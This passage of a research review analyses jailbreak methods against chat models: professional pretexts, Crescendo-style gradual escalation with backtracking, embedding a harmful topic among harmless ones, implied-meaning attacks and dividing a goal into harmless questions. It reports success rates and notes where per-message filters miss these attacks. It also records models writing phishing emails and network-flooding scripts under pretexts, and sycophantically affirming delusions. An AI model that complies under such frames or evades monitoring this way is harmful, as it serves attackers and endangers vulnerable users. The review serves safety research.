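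This is a correlation, but the researchers also intervened by adding the missing difference back at the start of the reply. In the best settings, this restored refusal for every request. They had derived the correction from the same requests, which makes the result look better, but related edits also reduced harmful answers on requests they had set aside. The method is still a crude defence, since one such edit raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

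### The novelist's request

In their July 2025 paper, Mustafa and colleagues tested a prompt that combines a claimed profession with a story. The user says they are a novelist and asks for background research for a character. Only the topic changed across the 15 tasks. The table gives the published rates, the counts they imply, and 95% Wilson intervals.

| Model | Successes out of 15 | Success rate | 95% interval |
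|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 15 | 100% | 80–100% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 15 | 100% | 80–100% |
| ChatGPT 4o | 10 | 66.7% | 42–85% |
| Qwen3 | 10 | 66.7% | 42–85% |
| Mistral | 4 | 26.7% | 11–52% |
| Gemini | 3 | 20% | 7–45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0% | 0–20% |

The gap between the top and the bottom is far too wide for chance. The gap between Mistral and Gemini is a single task.

The rates are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't state what counts as a success. Only three of the 15 tasks ask for instructions. Another three ask for stories, which a novelist's request hardly disguises, and the other nine ask for things like opinion pieces, false articles and a profane rant. The novelist asks for research, which most of these tasks don't call for. A model could explain how anti-vaccine arguments work without writing the persuasive essay that the task describes. The paper also gives no task-by-task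 results for this attack, so Gemini's three successes could be the three sets of dangerous instructions or three pieces of writing that some developers would allow.

The appendix suggests why the paper could report that expert impersonation no longer works and still find these successes. It lists two prompts that supposedly stopped working, without giving success rates. In one, the user claims an academic post. In the other, the model has to play a writer, which doesn't involve the user's credentials. The claim therefore seems to rest on a few old prompts of mixed type, and it would be a mistake to extend it to every claimed profession.

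Chowdhury and colleagues have better evidence on which part of a frame matters. They divided each frame into a persona with its assignment, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task and answer format, then tested all eight combinations of including or omitting these parts. Without a persona, adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised the share of harmful answers by 53.7 percentage points on average, and adding the scenario to the instructions raised it by 38.4 points. Adding the persona when the other two parts were already present raised it by only 12.4 points.

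The novelist's request also has a story and instructions about the form of the answer. If its parts work similarly, the claimed profession may have added little, although Chowdhury and colleagues used other frames on much smaller models.

### Academic and professional frames in 2026

Claimed purposes still worked on some newer models in March 2026. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in conversations of up to ten turns with a language model trained to jailbreak other models. A panel of the same three models scored each reply from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (complete and directly usable). Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them on the first turn.

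Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both immediately wrote a fake academic abstract when the attacker used an academic frame. The frame suited this task unusually well because a researcher might want a sample abstract, and the text looks the same whether or not anyone means to deceive with it. Claude also wrote a script for flooding a network with traffic after the attacker described the job as a stress test. GPT-5.2 refused a plain request for a phishing email, then gave a detailed answer when the attacker presented the same task as security training. Of the four cases, only this one includes a plain request for comparison, and the second try may have succeeded by luck.

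The study ran one conversation for each pairing of task and model. Two successes in five against Claude give a 95% interval of about 12% to 77%, and one in five against Gemini gives 4% to 62%. Gemini also faced fewer attacks, because the attacking model refused to write three of them. Owiredu-Ashley warns against treating the rates as stable properties of the models. The results show that a professional pretext could still, at least once, get a full answer from leading models of early 2026.

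Franco ran a larger test than *ADVERSA*. Besides the fixed templates, he tested an attack in which a language model rewrites each request using persuasive strategies such as appeals to authority, role-play and hypothetical scenarios. The attacker gets one try and no feedback. The attack succeeded on 3.00% of the 7,826 requests with Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% with Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% with the newer Claude Fable 5.1. Frames written for each request succeeded much more often than fixed templates on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the two models tested with both.

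With Fable 5.1, the persuasive rewrites succeeded on 15.7% of criminal and economic requests but only 1.2% of cybersecurity requests. Franco suggests that this model is more likely to comply when a professional purpose sounds plausible, as with a compliance team modelling fraud or a novelist writing a violent scene. The results are consistent with that explanation, but he reports persuasion as a single category, so they don't show how much of its success depended on a claimed profession.

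The apparent decline in resistance from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 also needs care, because Franco tested Fable 5.1 with a newer attacking model, which may have written better pretexts. He argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success rates about equally for all methods, but the rate rose much more for persuasion than for an automated search that revises its prompts. Among requests that drew any reply, persuasion's success rate rose from 0.7% to 9.5%, while the search's rose from 9.7% to 12.1%. This makes a real decline likely, though a single persuasive attempt may depend more on the attacker's writing than a search with many tries does. Franco defends only the direction of the change. He also tested the models without the extra filters and monitoring that a public product may have, and those safeguards could lower all these rates.

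### Whether the answers are any use

A novelist's scene has to be believable, but it doesn't have to work in real life. A model can satisfy such a request with confident but wrong detail, or with a plot that skips the difficult step. Critics of jailbreak research argue that many successes are like this. The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) warns that a model playing a character may invent things, which can look like a jailbreak without posing a real threat. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) similarly argues for judging an answer's accuracy and substance, not only how harmful it looks.

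How much accuracy matters depends on the task. A fake abstract or a hateful manifesto does its harm as text, so it only needs to be fluent, but instructions have to be correct. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) requires such answers to be relevant, factually correct, in a workable order and sufficiently complete. It acknowledges that a wrong answer is still a policy failure if the model should have refused. Mustafa and colleagues do not report checking the accuracy of the answer to the novelist's request. In *ADVERSA*, language models gave the network script its top score after reading it, which is weaker evidence that the script works than running it would be.

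The purpose of an answer is sometimes unclear. Franco read a random sample of replies that all five judges had rated harmful and found that about a fifth opened with a refusal or a defensive or educational framing. In one, the model declined to help with emotional abuse and then listed manipulation tactics as things "to recognise". He counts this as a jailbreak because the reply still gives the tactics. A charity that helps victims might publish much the same list, so how useful the answer is to an abuser depends on how much it adds to what the charity would publish.

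Researchers can't easily test whether dangerous instructions are correct, so they measure a jailbroken model's accuracy on harmless questions. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse subjects such as mathematics and biology, then used eight jailbreaks to get answers they could check. All the jailbreaks they tested got past the refusals on mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. The loss was close to zero for some attacks and highest for those in which another language model rewrites the request, possibly because the rewriting changes the question.

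A year later, researchers at Anthropic found much smaller losses in stronger models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to five sets of biology questions and compared each model's accuracy with and without a jailbreak. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. Jailbreaks based on role-play and prompt injection reduced accuracy less than most ciphers did, with single-digit losses in Claude Sonnet 4 and more capable models. Apparently, a capable model can stay in character and still answer correctly.

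The study is only indirect evidence about a novelist's request, because every jailbreak in its catalogue that uses a persona also uses some other technique. The questions were also harmless and multiple-choice, so the test measured whether a jailbreak distracts a model from a question it would answer anyway, not whether a model becomes vague when it partly complies with a harmful request. Jailbreaks may also reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average, even with a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful. Even so, Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop relying on jailbreaks to make a model's answers worse when they argue that the model is safe.

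## Gradual escalation over a conversation, from Crescendo to the controlled tests of 2026

Multi-turn escalation spreads the pretext and the question over several messages, whereas the novelist's request puts both in one. The user begins with an ordinary question about a subject, then asks for a little more each time, until the model writes something it would have refused at the start.

Gradual escalation can work because a chat model generates each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies. If it has already discussed a subject in some detail, slightly more detail is a more natural continuation than a refusal. Wei and colleagues' idea of competing objectives explains this fairly well, although here the model itself wrote much of the text that makes a refusal unlikely. The final message may also refer to an earlier reply without naming the subject,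 so a filter that checks only that message finds nothing forbidden.

Ordinary conversations also become more detailed. A nursing student might ask about a disease, then its treatment, then doses, so a filter can't treat increasing detail alone as a warning sign.

### Crescendo in 2024

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan at Microsoft introduced Crescendo, the best-known attack of this kind, in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024). They compare it to the "foot-in-the-door" tactic, where someone who agrees to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one. The comparison describes the pattern but doesn't explain why it works on language models, which may not share a person's wish to appear consistent.

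The Crescendo paper first tested the attack by hand, using ten tasks on seven systems from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The researchers allowed themselves four attempts per task. When a model refused, they usually edited the refused message and sent it again, which they call backtracking. They report success in 69 of the 70 combinations of task and system. In two of the 69, Google's output filter caught the reply, and they confirmed the success by using the model without the filter. So an output filter can still block a reply after the conversation has got past the model's refusal training.

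To measure what the earlier turns contributed, the Crescendo paper examined a three-message conversation that led Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. The model's next-word probabilities were available, so the paper compared how likely its reply was to begin with a word signaling agreement or one signaling refusal. The second message had a 36.2% chance of success on its own and a 99.99% chance after the first. The third had a 99.9% chance after both earlier messages, but a 17.3% chance after only the second.

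The most informative comparison kept both earlier messages and changed only the final one. When that message named the swear word outright instead of referring back to the model's own text, the chance of success fell below 1%. The conversation's length and subject stayed the same, so neither can explain the difference. However, the result comes from one short conversation about swearing, with one model that is now old, and the measure covers only how the reply begins.

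Russinovich and colleagues also built a tool that automates the attack. GPT-4 writes each message after reading the target's last reply, for up to ten rounds. If the target refuses, the tool deletes the refused message from the target's history and tries another wording, up to ten times. In a test of 50 harmful requests, with ten separate conversations for each, the attack succeeded in 56.2% of conversations when GPT-4 was the target and 82.6% when Gemini Pro was. At least one of the ten conversations succeeded for 98% of the requests with GPT-4 as the target and for all of them with Gemini Pro.

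According to the abstract, the tool performed 29–61% better than other attacks on GPT-4. These percentages match the gap between Crescendo's success rate and each rival's, divided by Crescendo's rate, which is an unusual way to express an improvement. Crescendo led by 16 to 34 percentage points on GPT-4 and by 40 to 59 on Gemini Pro.

The tool failed with GPT-4 on nine of 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, but the researchers then succeeded on all nine by hand. Also in 2024, researchers at Scale AI studied conversations led by human red-teamers and reached the conclusion stated in their paper's title, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. The red-teamers could pursue several lines of conversation and drop the ones that failed, so escalation within one conversation doesn't fully explain their successes.

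### Rates on later models

In July 2025, Mustafa and colleagues tested Crescendo on the 15 tasks from the original paper. Success rates ranged from 0% with Claude Sonnet 4 to 66.7% (ten tasks) with DeepSeek V3. The 2024 tool had succeeded at least once on all 15 with Claude 3 Opus, so Anthropic's models seem to have become considerably more resistant to the attack. But the tool had ten conversations per task, and the 2025 test may have allowed fewer.

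A larger test in May 2026 suggests that newer Claude models are not immune. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, ran Crescendo on 21 models with 159 HarmBench requests, a controlled budget and the same automated judge throughout. These are some of their results:

| Model | Success rate of Crescendo |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.8% |
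| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 49.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8% |
| GPT-5 | 25.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% |

The requests, attacking model and judge all differ from those of 2025, so the table doesn't show that Claude became weaker between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. The rates also include any request that a model would have answered if asked directly. Still, the differences between models are too large to be due to chance. They don't simply follow capability either, since Gemini 3 Pro was far more vulnerable than the older GPT-5. Developers have since replaced most of these models.

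Zhang and colleagues also combined Crescendo's way of writing messages with another attack's way of handling failures. The combination beat both original attacks on 19 of the 21 models. Plain Crescendo did better on the other two, which were the Claude models.

Crescendo has also worked on a model trained with "circuit breakers", a defence meant to disrupt the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), an automated scorer counted 54.2% of the Crescendo attacks on this model as successful. That rate is uncertain because such scorers' results didn't always match the researchers' own definition of success. The researchers therefore carried out five attacks by hand to confirm that the method worked.

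### Attacker, target and judge

By August 2026 there were enough of these attacks for a review to cover 45 of them. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks*, describe them all with one formal model. It has an attacker with a harmful goal T, a target model and a judge. For a single conversation, let H be the messages and replies so far, and σ the attacker's current strategy. At turn t, the attacker writes a message q and the target gives a reply r:

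$$q_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid T, H_{t-1}, \sigma_t), \qquad r_t \sim \mathcal{V}(\cdot \mid q_t, H_{t-1}).$$

Here π is the attacker's way of choosing messages and 𝒱 is the target model. The goal T appears only in the first expression because the attacker knows the goal, while the target's replies depend only on the conversation.

The judge then gives the output a score s for how well it fulfils T. The attack succeeds if the score reaches a threshold τ at any turn within the limit N:

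$$s_t \ge \tau \quad \text{for some } t \le N.$$

This definition makes repeated attempts part of the measurement. As with repeated sampling, each extra reply gives the judge another chance to mistake a harmless reply for a harmful one, which could account for some of the reported advantage of multi-turn attacks.

Li and colleagues sort the attacks into groups by how they organise the harmful intent. Dialogue escalation builds context that makes the final request look natural. Strategy refinement changes the plan in response to the target's replies. Trajectory branching explores several related conversations and uses the results of one to steer the others. Session splitting divides the goal among separate conversations and combines the answers elsewhere. An attack can belong to more than one group, and Crescendo belongs to the first two.

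They also ask whether a monitor needs to see one turn, a whole session (one conversation from start to finish), or several linked sessions to detect the intent. One turn is enough for six of the 45 methods they list, while 28 require a whole session and 11 require linked sessions. If that is right, a filter that checks messages one at a time would miss the intent of most known multi-turn attacks.

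These labels come from reading how each attack works. The researchers didn't test what a monitor at each scope would catch, and they ran no experiments on branching or splitting. The labels also concern the attacker's intent, but a safeguard can check other things, such as the reply. An escalating conversation may end in a reply that is plainly harmful by itself, like the two that Google's filter caught in 2024. Whole-conversation monitoring matters most when the last reply is harmful only in light of what came before, or when a developer wants to stop the attack earlier.

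### Order, length and repetition

Carefully planned attacks also tend to involve longer conversations and more messages, so a high success rate doesn't show whether the planning, the length or the number of messages matters. Li and colleagues ran two experiments to separate these factors.

The first test used Foot-In-The-Door (FITD), a 2025 attack that starts with safe, related topics and gradually moves to more sensitive ones. The test compared it with asking plainly once, and with repeating the request in slightly different words after each refusal, up to ten times. FITD also had ten turns. The test used 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged the replies.

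| Target model | Asked once | Repeated | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repetition added two to six percentage points, while escalation added 39 to 62. This is good evidence that escalation's effect is not due to repeated asking alone.

The comparison is weaker evidence about retries in general. The repeated requests all belong to one conversation, so each new try follows a string of refusals. If models tend to stay consistent with their earlier replies, those refusals should make another refusal more likely. Retrying in fresh chats would avoid this. The repeated request is also undisguised, so the test compares a developed attack with a bare question. FITD also retries and inserts intermediate steps when the target refuses, so it differs from the control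 in more than the order of its messages.

The size of the effect may also depend on the judge. Zhang and colleagues measured a success rate of 86.8% for FITD on GPT-4o with FITD's own judge, but only 17.6% when they required three judges to agree. Crescendo's rate fell only from 74.2% to 64.8% under the same rule. Li and colleagues used a different judge, so their 71% would not necessarily fall as far. Stricter judging would probably lower the rate for repeated requests too. Escalation would probably still have a higher success rate than repeated requests, but perhaps by a much smaller margin.

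The second experiment changed the order of messages more directly. It used MRCJ, another escalation method, with questions labeled by how malicious they are. It compared three conditions with the same number of turns. The questions before the final request became steadily more malicious in the first, all stayed mild in the second, and came in mixed order of maliciousness in the third. The experiment used 50 final requests and targeted seven open-weight models, most of them old by 2026.

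Averaged over the seven models, the rising order succeeded 89% of the time, the mild questions 77% and the mixed order 60%. The rising order clearly beat both alternatives only on Llama 3, although Li and colleagues write that it gave the best results on every model. On Llama 3 it succeeded on 41 of 50 requests, against 24 for the mixed order and 23 for the mild questions. On three other models it beat the better alternative by two to four requests out of 50, which could easily be chance, and on the remaining three it tied with one of the alternatives.

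The mild questions, which never escalate, did as well as escalation on two models and nearly as well on two others. For those four models, a few turns of related conversation may have been enough, whatever the order. The mixed order did very badly on the two models with the smallest gap between mild questions and escalation, both versions of an early model called Vicuna. It succeeded on about a quarter of requests there, while the other orders succeeded on nearly all. Perhaps a malicious question near the start drew a refusal that affected the rest of the conversation.

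A follow-up test weakens the case for a single best order. The researchers kept the starting point, the final level and the number of steps fixed, and varied how quickly the questions became more malicious. The final success rate on the Qwen2 model ranged from 10% to 100% depending on the schedule. With one schedule, the success rate reached 90% at the second step but fell to 10% by the fourth, which counts against the idea that a longer conversation steadily weakens a model's refusals.

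### Attacks that succeed with the first message

If gradual escalation explains the success of multi-turn attacks, most successes should come late in the conversation. In some studies they come at once.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PsychJail*, trained a small language model to attack other models through persuasion. The attacker has five turns and can use 40 techniques from social psychology. Before each message, it analyses how the target has reacted so far. Against four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it succeeded on 87.3% of requests on average, slightly more than the best of ten other attacks.

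On all four models, the median successful attack took only one turn. The opening message alone succeeded on 63% to 71% of the 543 test requests, or between two thirds and five sixths of the attack's eventual successes. Most requests therefore needed no escalation, though the attack's designers had argued that it would be necessary because a well-trained target would refuse a request made without any lead-up.

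The training partly explains this, because the reward for a success was divided by the number of the turn in which it occurred. Successes came in later turns at the start of training and in earlier turns as training went on. But when the researchers removed this preference for speed, the success rate fell only from 93.0% to 90.4% on the model they used for the test. The attacker could apparently learn an effective opening message for these targets, and the reward encouraged it to do so. Larger commercial models might take more turns to jailbreak.

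Attacks may sometimes succeed early on stronger models too. Three of the four jailbreaks in Owiredu-Ashley's tests came on the first turn. Even Crescendo sometimes needed no escalation. Russinovich and colleagues list the fewest turns in which their tool succeeded for each of 15 tasks on five models, and in 13 of the 75 combinations it needed only one. Each figure is the quickest success from ten conversations, so a typical success took longer, and some tasks needed six turns or more.

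In *PsychJail*, the success rate rose by the second turn from 63% to 91% on Mistral and from 67% to 78% on Llama. But a second persuasive message sent in a fresh chat might have raised it just as much, and the study did not test this.

### Conversations compared with fresh attempts

Several studies compare conversations with single messages, but they rarely give both the same number of attempts. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports 86% success for attacks over five turns and 35% for single messages, and attributes the difference to gradual build-up and feedback from the target. But five independent single-message attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Real attempts would probably do somewhat worse because some requests are harder than others, but retries could still account for much of the gap.

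*MultiBreak* (2026) tests the same harmful goals as single messages and as multi-turn conversations, and finds that attack success rises with the number of turns. A separate program wrote the single-message versions, so the result also depends on how good that program is. In *PsychJail*'s comparison of attacks, the choice of method mattered more than the number of turns. Chain of Attack, a multi-turn method, succeeded on 5.8% of requests, compared with 63.6% for the best single-message attack.

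The original Crescendo paper contains a closer comparison than its headline figures suggest. One of its rivals was many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a single prompt with examples of compliance. Both attacks had ten runs per request, but a Crescendo run could last ten rounds and a many-shot run was a single message. Ten many-shot runs therefore used about as many messages as one Crescendo run. Counted this way, the order reverses:

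| Test | One Crescendo conversation | Ten many-shot attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 50 requests | 56.2% | 86.0% |
| Gemini Pro, 50 requests | 82.6% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4, 100 HarmBench requests | 63.2% | 70% |

The many-shot prompts contained around 100 examples each, far more text than a person would casually type, and the models date from 2024. But the figures show that repeated attempts can be very effective when each one is a strong attack in a fresh chat. Li and colleagues found that repetition barely helps, but they repeated a bare request in a conversation that already contained refusals.

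Retries also happen within conversations. When Crescendo's tool deletes a refused message and rephrases it, the target responds again with no record of having refused. Russinovich and colleagues tested GPT-4 with and without this backtracking. Without it, some tasks, such as political misinformation, succeeded every time, but others became much harder, and extra turns only partly made up for it. Researchers don't always test Crescendo with the same limits. *PsychoPass* (2026), for instance, allows eight turns and two backtracks.

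Zhang and colleagues measured how much five attacks depend on this kind of search. In the generous condition, each attack followed its original design with up to 50 exchanges. In the restricted condition, each had at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, and couldn't start again. Across four models, the restrictions lowered the success rates of three attacks by 12 to 36 percentage points. Crescendo's success rate changed by at most five points and sometimes rose. This suggests that Crescendo doesn't depend on a very large number of tries, although even the restricted condition allowed some.

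They also swapped parts between attacks and found that the way an attack writes its messages made the most difference. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two attacks that write each message after reading the target's last reply, did best under the strictest conditions. This suggests that earlier replies may help by guiding the attacker's next message, as well as by changing the context for the target.

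Li and colleagues found something similar when they ran three versions of X-Teaming with the same number of turns and retries. A version that followed a fixed plan succeeded on 54% of requests with GPT-4o and 27% with Gemini 3.1 Flash. A version in which a language model considered the whole conversation before choosing its next move succeeded on 82% and 47%. This version also had several plans to choose from, so feedback may not explain the whole difference.

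*M2S* (2025) rewrote multi-turn jailbreaks as single prompts and found that they worked about as well, and on many models better. If success required the target to commit itself step by step, removing its replies should have weakened the attack. The result is easier to explain if the conversation mainly gave the attacker feedback for finding an effective set of requests, which could still work when sent together. But the single prompts were made from existing conversations, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could have found them without the multi-turn exchange.

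The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a retry. Escalation clearly beats repeating the same plain question, which does little. There is much less evidence that it beats an equal number of well-disguised messages in fresh chats, and the 2024 figures suggest the opposite. A fair test would give both kinds of attacker the same language model, the same number of replies from the target and the same judge. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend that researchers set the number of attempts in advance, which would at least make such comparisons possible.

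If gradual escalation succeeds mainly because of the earlier turns, a safeguard has to follow the whole conversation. But if fresh attempts work just as well, someone can start a new chat after every refusal, and a monitor that examines each conversation separately will miss the pattern.

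## A harmful request among harmless ones, and meaning left to implication

A user can also hide a harmful purpose without escalating. Papers on jailbreaks often treat three ways of doing this as one. In embedding, the user places a harmful item among harmless ones and asks for a single piece of writing that covers them all, so the harmful item is still stated plainly. With implied meaning, no sentence states anything harmful, and a reader has to infer the harm from the sentences together. In division, the user breaks a harmful goal into questions that are each harmless, then combines the answers. The term "implication chaining" fits implied meaning best but could also cover division.

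Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define division formally. If h is the harmful goal and q₁ to qₖ are the user's requests, then

$$\bigcup_i q_i \models h \quad \text{and} \quad q_i \nvDash h \ \text{ for every } i.$$

In words, the requests together accomplish the goal, but none does so alone. Embedding breaks the second condition because one item is harmful by itself, so checking each item separately could find it. Implied meaning fits the formula poorly. The sentences may not state h even when read together, because the reader also has to supply knowledge about people or society.

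### Embedding

Mustafa and colleagues tested embedding in July 2025 on the same 15 tasks and seven chat models as the novelist's request. It succeeded on every task with Mistral, Gemini and Grok 3, on 86.7% with ChatGPT 4o, on 73.3% with Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3, and on 40% with Claude Sonnet 4. Embedding was the simplest of the three attacks and averaged 82%, compared with 54% for the novelist's request and 31% for Crescendo, although the novelist's request did better on DeepSeek V3.

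It was the only attack that worked on Claude Sonnet 4, with six successes out of 15. The others had none, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. According to the appendix, the six were two of the three sets of dangerous instructions, both texts about self-harm, a profane rant and a fight scene. The attack failed on all the misinformation tasks. It would be very odd for a model to explain how to make a toxin but refuse to write an article denying climate change. Perhaps Claude mentioned the dangerous subjects in a story without explaining much, and the researchers counted that as a success.

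Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested the same idea more thoroughly in an earlier study, *Deceptive Delight*. The team wrote 40 harmful topics, embedded each in five different ways and ran every version five times on eight models, for a total of 8,000 attempts. A language model scored the replies, and an attempt succeeded if the reply scored at least 3 out of 5 for both harmfulness and quality. On average, 64.6% of attempts succeeded, compared with 5.8% when the team asked about the same topics directly. Mustafa and colleagues have no such baseline, so *Deceptive Delight* is better evidence that embedding itself makes a difference.

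Unit 42 switched off the content filters that would normally check prompts and replies, to test only the models' own refusal training. Mustafa and colleagues tested publicly available models with whatever safeguards they already had. Filters could matter a good deal, since a successful reply contains the harmful passage in plain words. Unit 42 argues that the harmless text around the passage would mislead a filter, but it didn't run the attack with filters on. It also kept the eight models anonymous, so readers can't tell which are still in use.

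In both studies, sexual content was comparatively hard to get this way. The two pornography tasks were the only ones that failed with ChatGPT 4o, and on most models Unit 42 found much lower success rates for sexual and hateful topics than for violence.

Unit 42 attributes the attack's success to the model's limited "attention span", which leads it to concentrate on the harmless topics and overlook the harmful one. If distraction were the only cause, adding harmless topics should make the attack work better, but the team found that it didn't necessarily help. Another possible explanation is Wei and colleagues' idea of competing objectives. Writing a text that connects several subjects is an ordinary task, and the model can't complete it if it declines one of them. Both studies also ran the attack over several turns, so escalation may account for some of its success. Neither study tested these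 explanations against each other.

### Meaning that no sentence states

People leave much of what they mean unsaid. "It's cold in here" can be a request to close the window, and linguists call that implied request an implicature. Someone who says "Tom has stopped smoking" takes for granted that Tom used to smoke, which is a presupposition.

Language models can often follow such hints. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) reports that some leading models approach human performance on selected tests of implicature, while smaller ones often take remarks literally. *DRInQ* (2026) found that models also sometimes accept an implied meaning that is possible but that people wouldn't normally infer. In one exchange between siblings, models inferred condescension where people saw cooperation. A chat model that mistakenly inferred danger in this way would refuse harmless requests.

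Much of the evidence that models miss users' intentions comes from research on users in distress. Someone may mention a painful event and then ask an ordinary factual question whose answer could help them hurt themselves. Mustafa and colleagues use an example of this kind to illustrate implication chaining, though the user in it may not be an attacker. If the model fails to connect the question to the event, a sincere user gets a dangerous answer for the same reason an attacker would.

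Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) studied chat models as therapists in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*. They drew 17 features of good care from ten clinical guidelines and manuals, then used some of them to test how models such as GPT-4o respond to suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations and mania. The models, including larger and newer ones, responded inappropriately to some of these conditions. For example, they encouraged delusional thinking, which Moore and colleagues attribute to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. A sycophantic model may detect the problem and still agree with the user, so better inference alone would not fix this.

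*Between Help and Harm* (2025) found a similar gap between noticing and responding. All the models it tested had trouble with indirect or ambiguous messages from people in crisis. They could label these messages as signs of a crisis, but they tended to give neutral, accurate answers with little or no attempt to assess the risk. Chowdhury and colleagues' role-play experiments showed a comparable gap inside models.

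More reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model consider a user's implied intent. In *Beyond Context*, Hussain, Salahuddin and Papadimitratos (2025) tested emotional and academic framings on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, considering both attackers and people in genuine crisis. In their reasoning modes, the models gave more precise facts without questioning why the user wanted them. Claude Opus 4.1 was a partial exception, sometimes putting the user's likely intent ahead of providing information. Hussain and colleagues blame the architecture of current language models, but this exception makes that doubtful. Opus 4.1 is a language model too, so differences in training seem a likelier cause.

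Developers have begun to train models for this problem. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes training ChatGPT to recognise when earlier signs of distress or harmful intent change the meaning of an ordinary request. For rare, serious cases, a separate model also writes short notes about earlier conversations, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time. In OpenAI's own tests on long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests across several conversations, they improved by 39% and 52% respectively on GPT-5.5 Instant.

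OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so we can't tell much from these figures about how often the model still fails. If they are relative, a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The tests also used deliberately difficult cases. OpenAI checked for side effects and found that people had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes.

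Outside tests from October 2026 still found differences between chatbots. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), four chatbots received the same opening message from a simulated teenage girl. Claude and GPT-5.5 asked directly about suicidal intent in their first reply. Gemini later described an implied wish to die as a desire for peace and suggested distractions, without mentioning her safety or offering a referral. This is a single exchange, so it can't show how often Gemini makes this mistake. The study reports high-intensity harm in 8–12% of cases for Claude and 10–23% for GPT-5.5.

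A refusal would not have been right in that conversation either. *DistressBench* (2026), which evaluated 25 leading models against 6,901 criteria written by clinicians, warns that poor refusals can discourage people from seeking help. Its criteria cover whether a model recognises distress, responds with suitable empathy and directs the user to human help. Experts did not fully agree on what counts as recognition, because the standard did not specify whether a reply must name the distress or can show understanding in other ways.

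### Implied meaning as an attack

In July 2025, Mustafa and colleagues wrote that no standalone paper yet focused on implication chaining. That is no longer true, at least for implied meaning, because *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid* (Chen, Zi and colleagues, August 2026) builds an attack around presupposition and implicature. But implied meaning is not yet a standard category; the review of multi-turn attacks by Li and colleagues has a category for divided tasks but none for implied meaning.

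The attack of Chen and colleagues uses text that conveys a prejudice without any openly hostile word. The target model works out the unstated assumption itself and then produces further prejudiced content from it. They tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B on three kinds of social harm. Averaged over the four models, the success rates were:

| Type of content | Asked directly | Crescendo | Using presupposition | Using implicature |
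|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | 54% | 46% | 94% | 98% |
| Implied hate speech | 7% | 3% | 80% | 78% |
| Discriminatory code | 9% | 3% | 60% | 25% |

The stereotype results are the least informative, since the models already produced the content more than half the time when asked directly. It is also debatable whether these outputs are harmful, because a model that spells out what a prejudiced speaker assumes and would conclude may be describing the prejudice without endorsing it. A teacher or content moderator might want that. This objection is weaker for discriminatory code, which could lead to unfair treatment if someone ran it. For that code, the presupposition version still raised the rate from 9% to 60%.

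Crescendo did worse than a direct request on all three types of content, so it was a weak baseline in this test. Chen and colleagues also chose benchmarks where the harm is largely implicit, so their results don't show that implication can extract dangerous instructions, which are usually useful only when stated in full.

Mustafa and colleagues describe implication chaining as relying on the model missing the connection. But in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the attack could work only if the models understood the implied meaning, which they then failed to treat as a reason to decline. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training mostly pairs openly harmful requests with refusals and rarely covers meanings that depend on unstated context. This is close to what Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalisation. If they are right, a model that is better at recognising implied meaning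 would not necessarily be safer.

Implied harm can also arise between media, as when a picture and its caption are hateful only together.

### Goals divided into harmless questions

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who used chat models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters, answers to interview questions and similar help. Each answer was reasonable on its own, because an honest applicant could have sent the same question and deserved the same help. The harm came from combining the answers, which a model can't detect if the questions arrive in separate chats.

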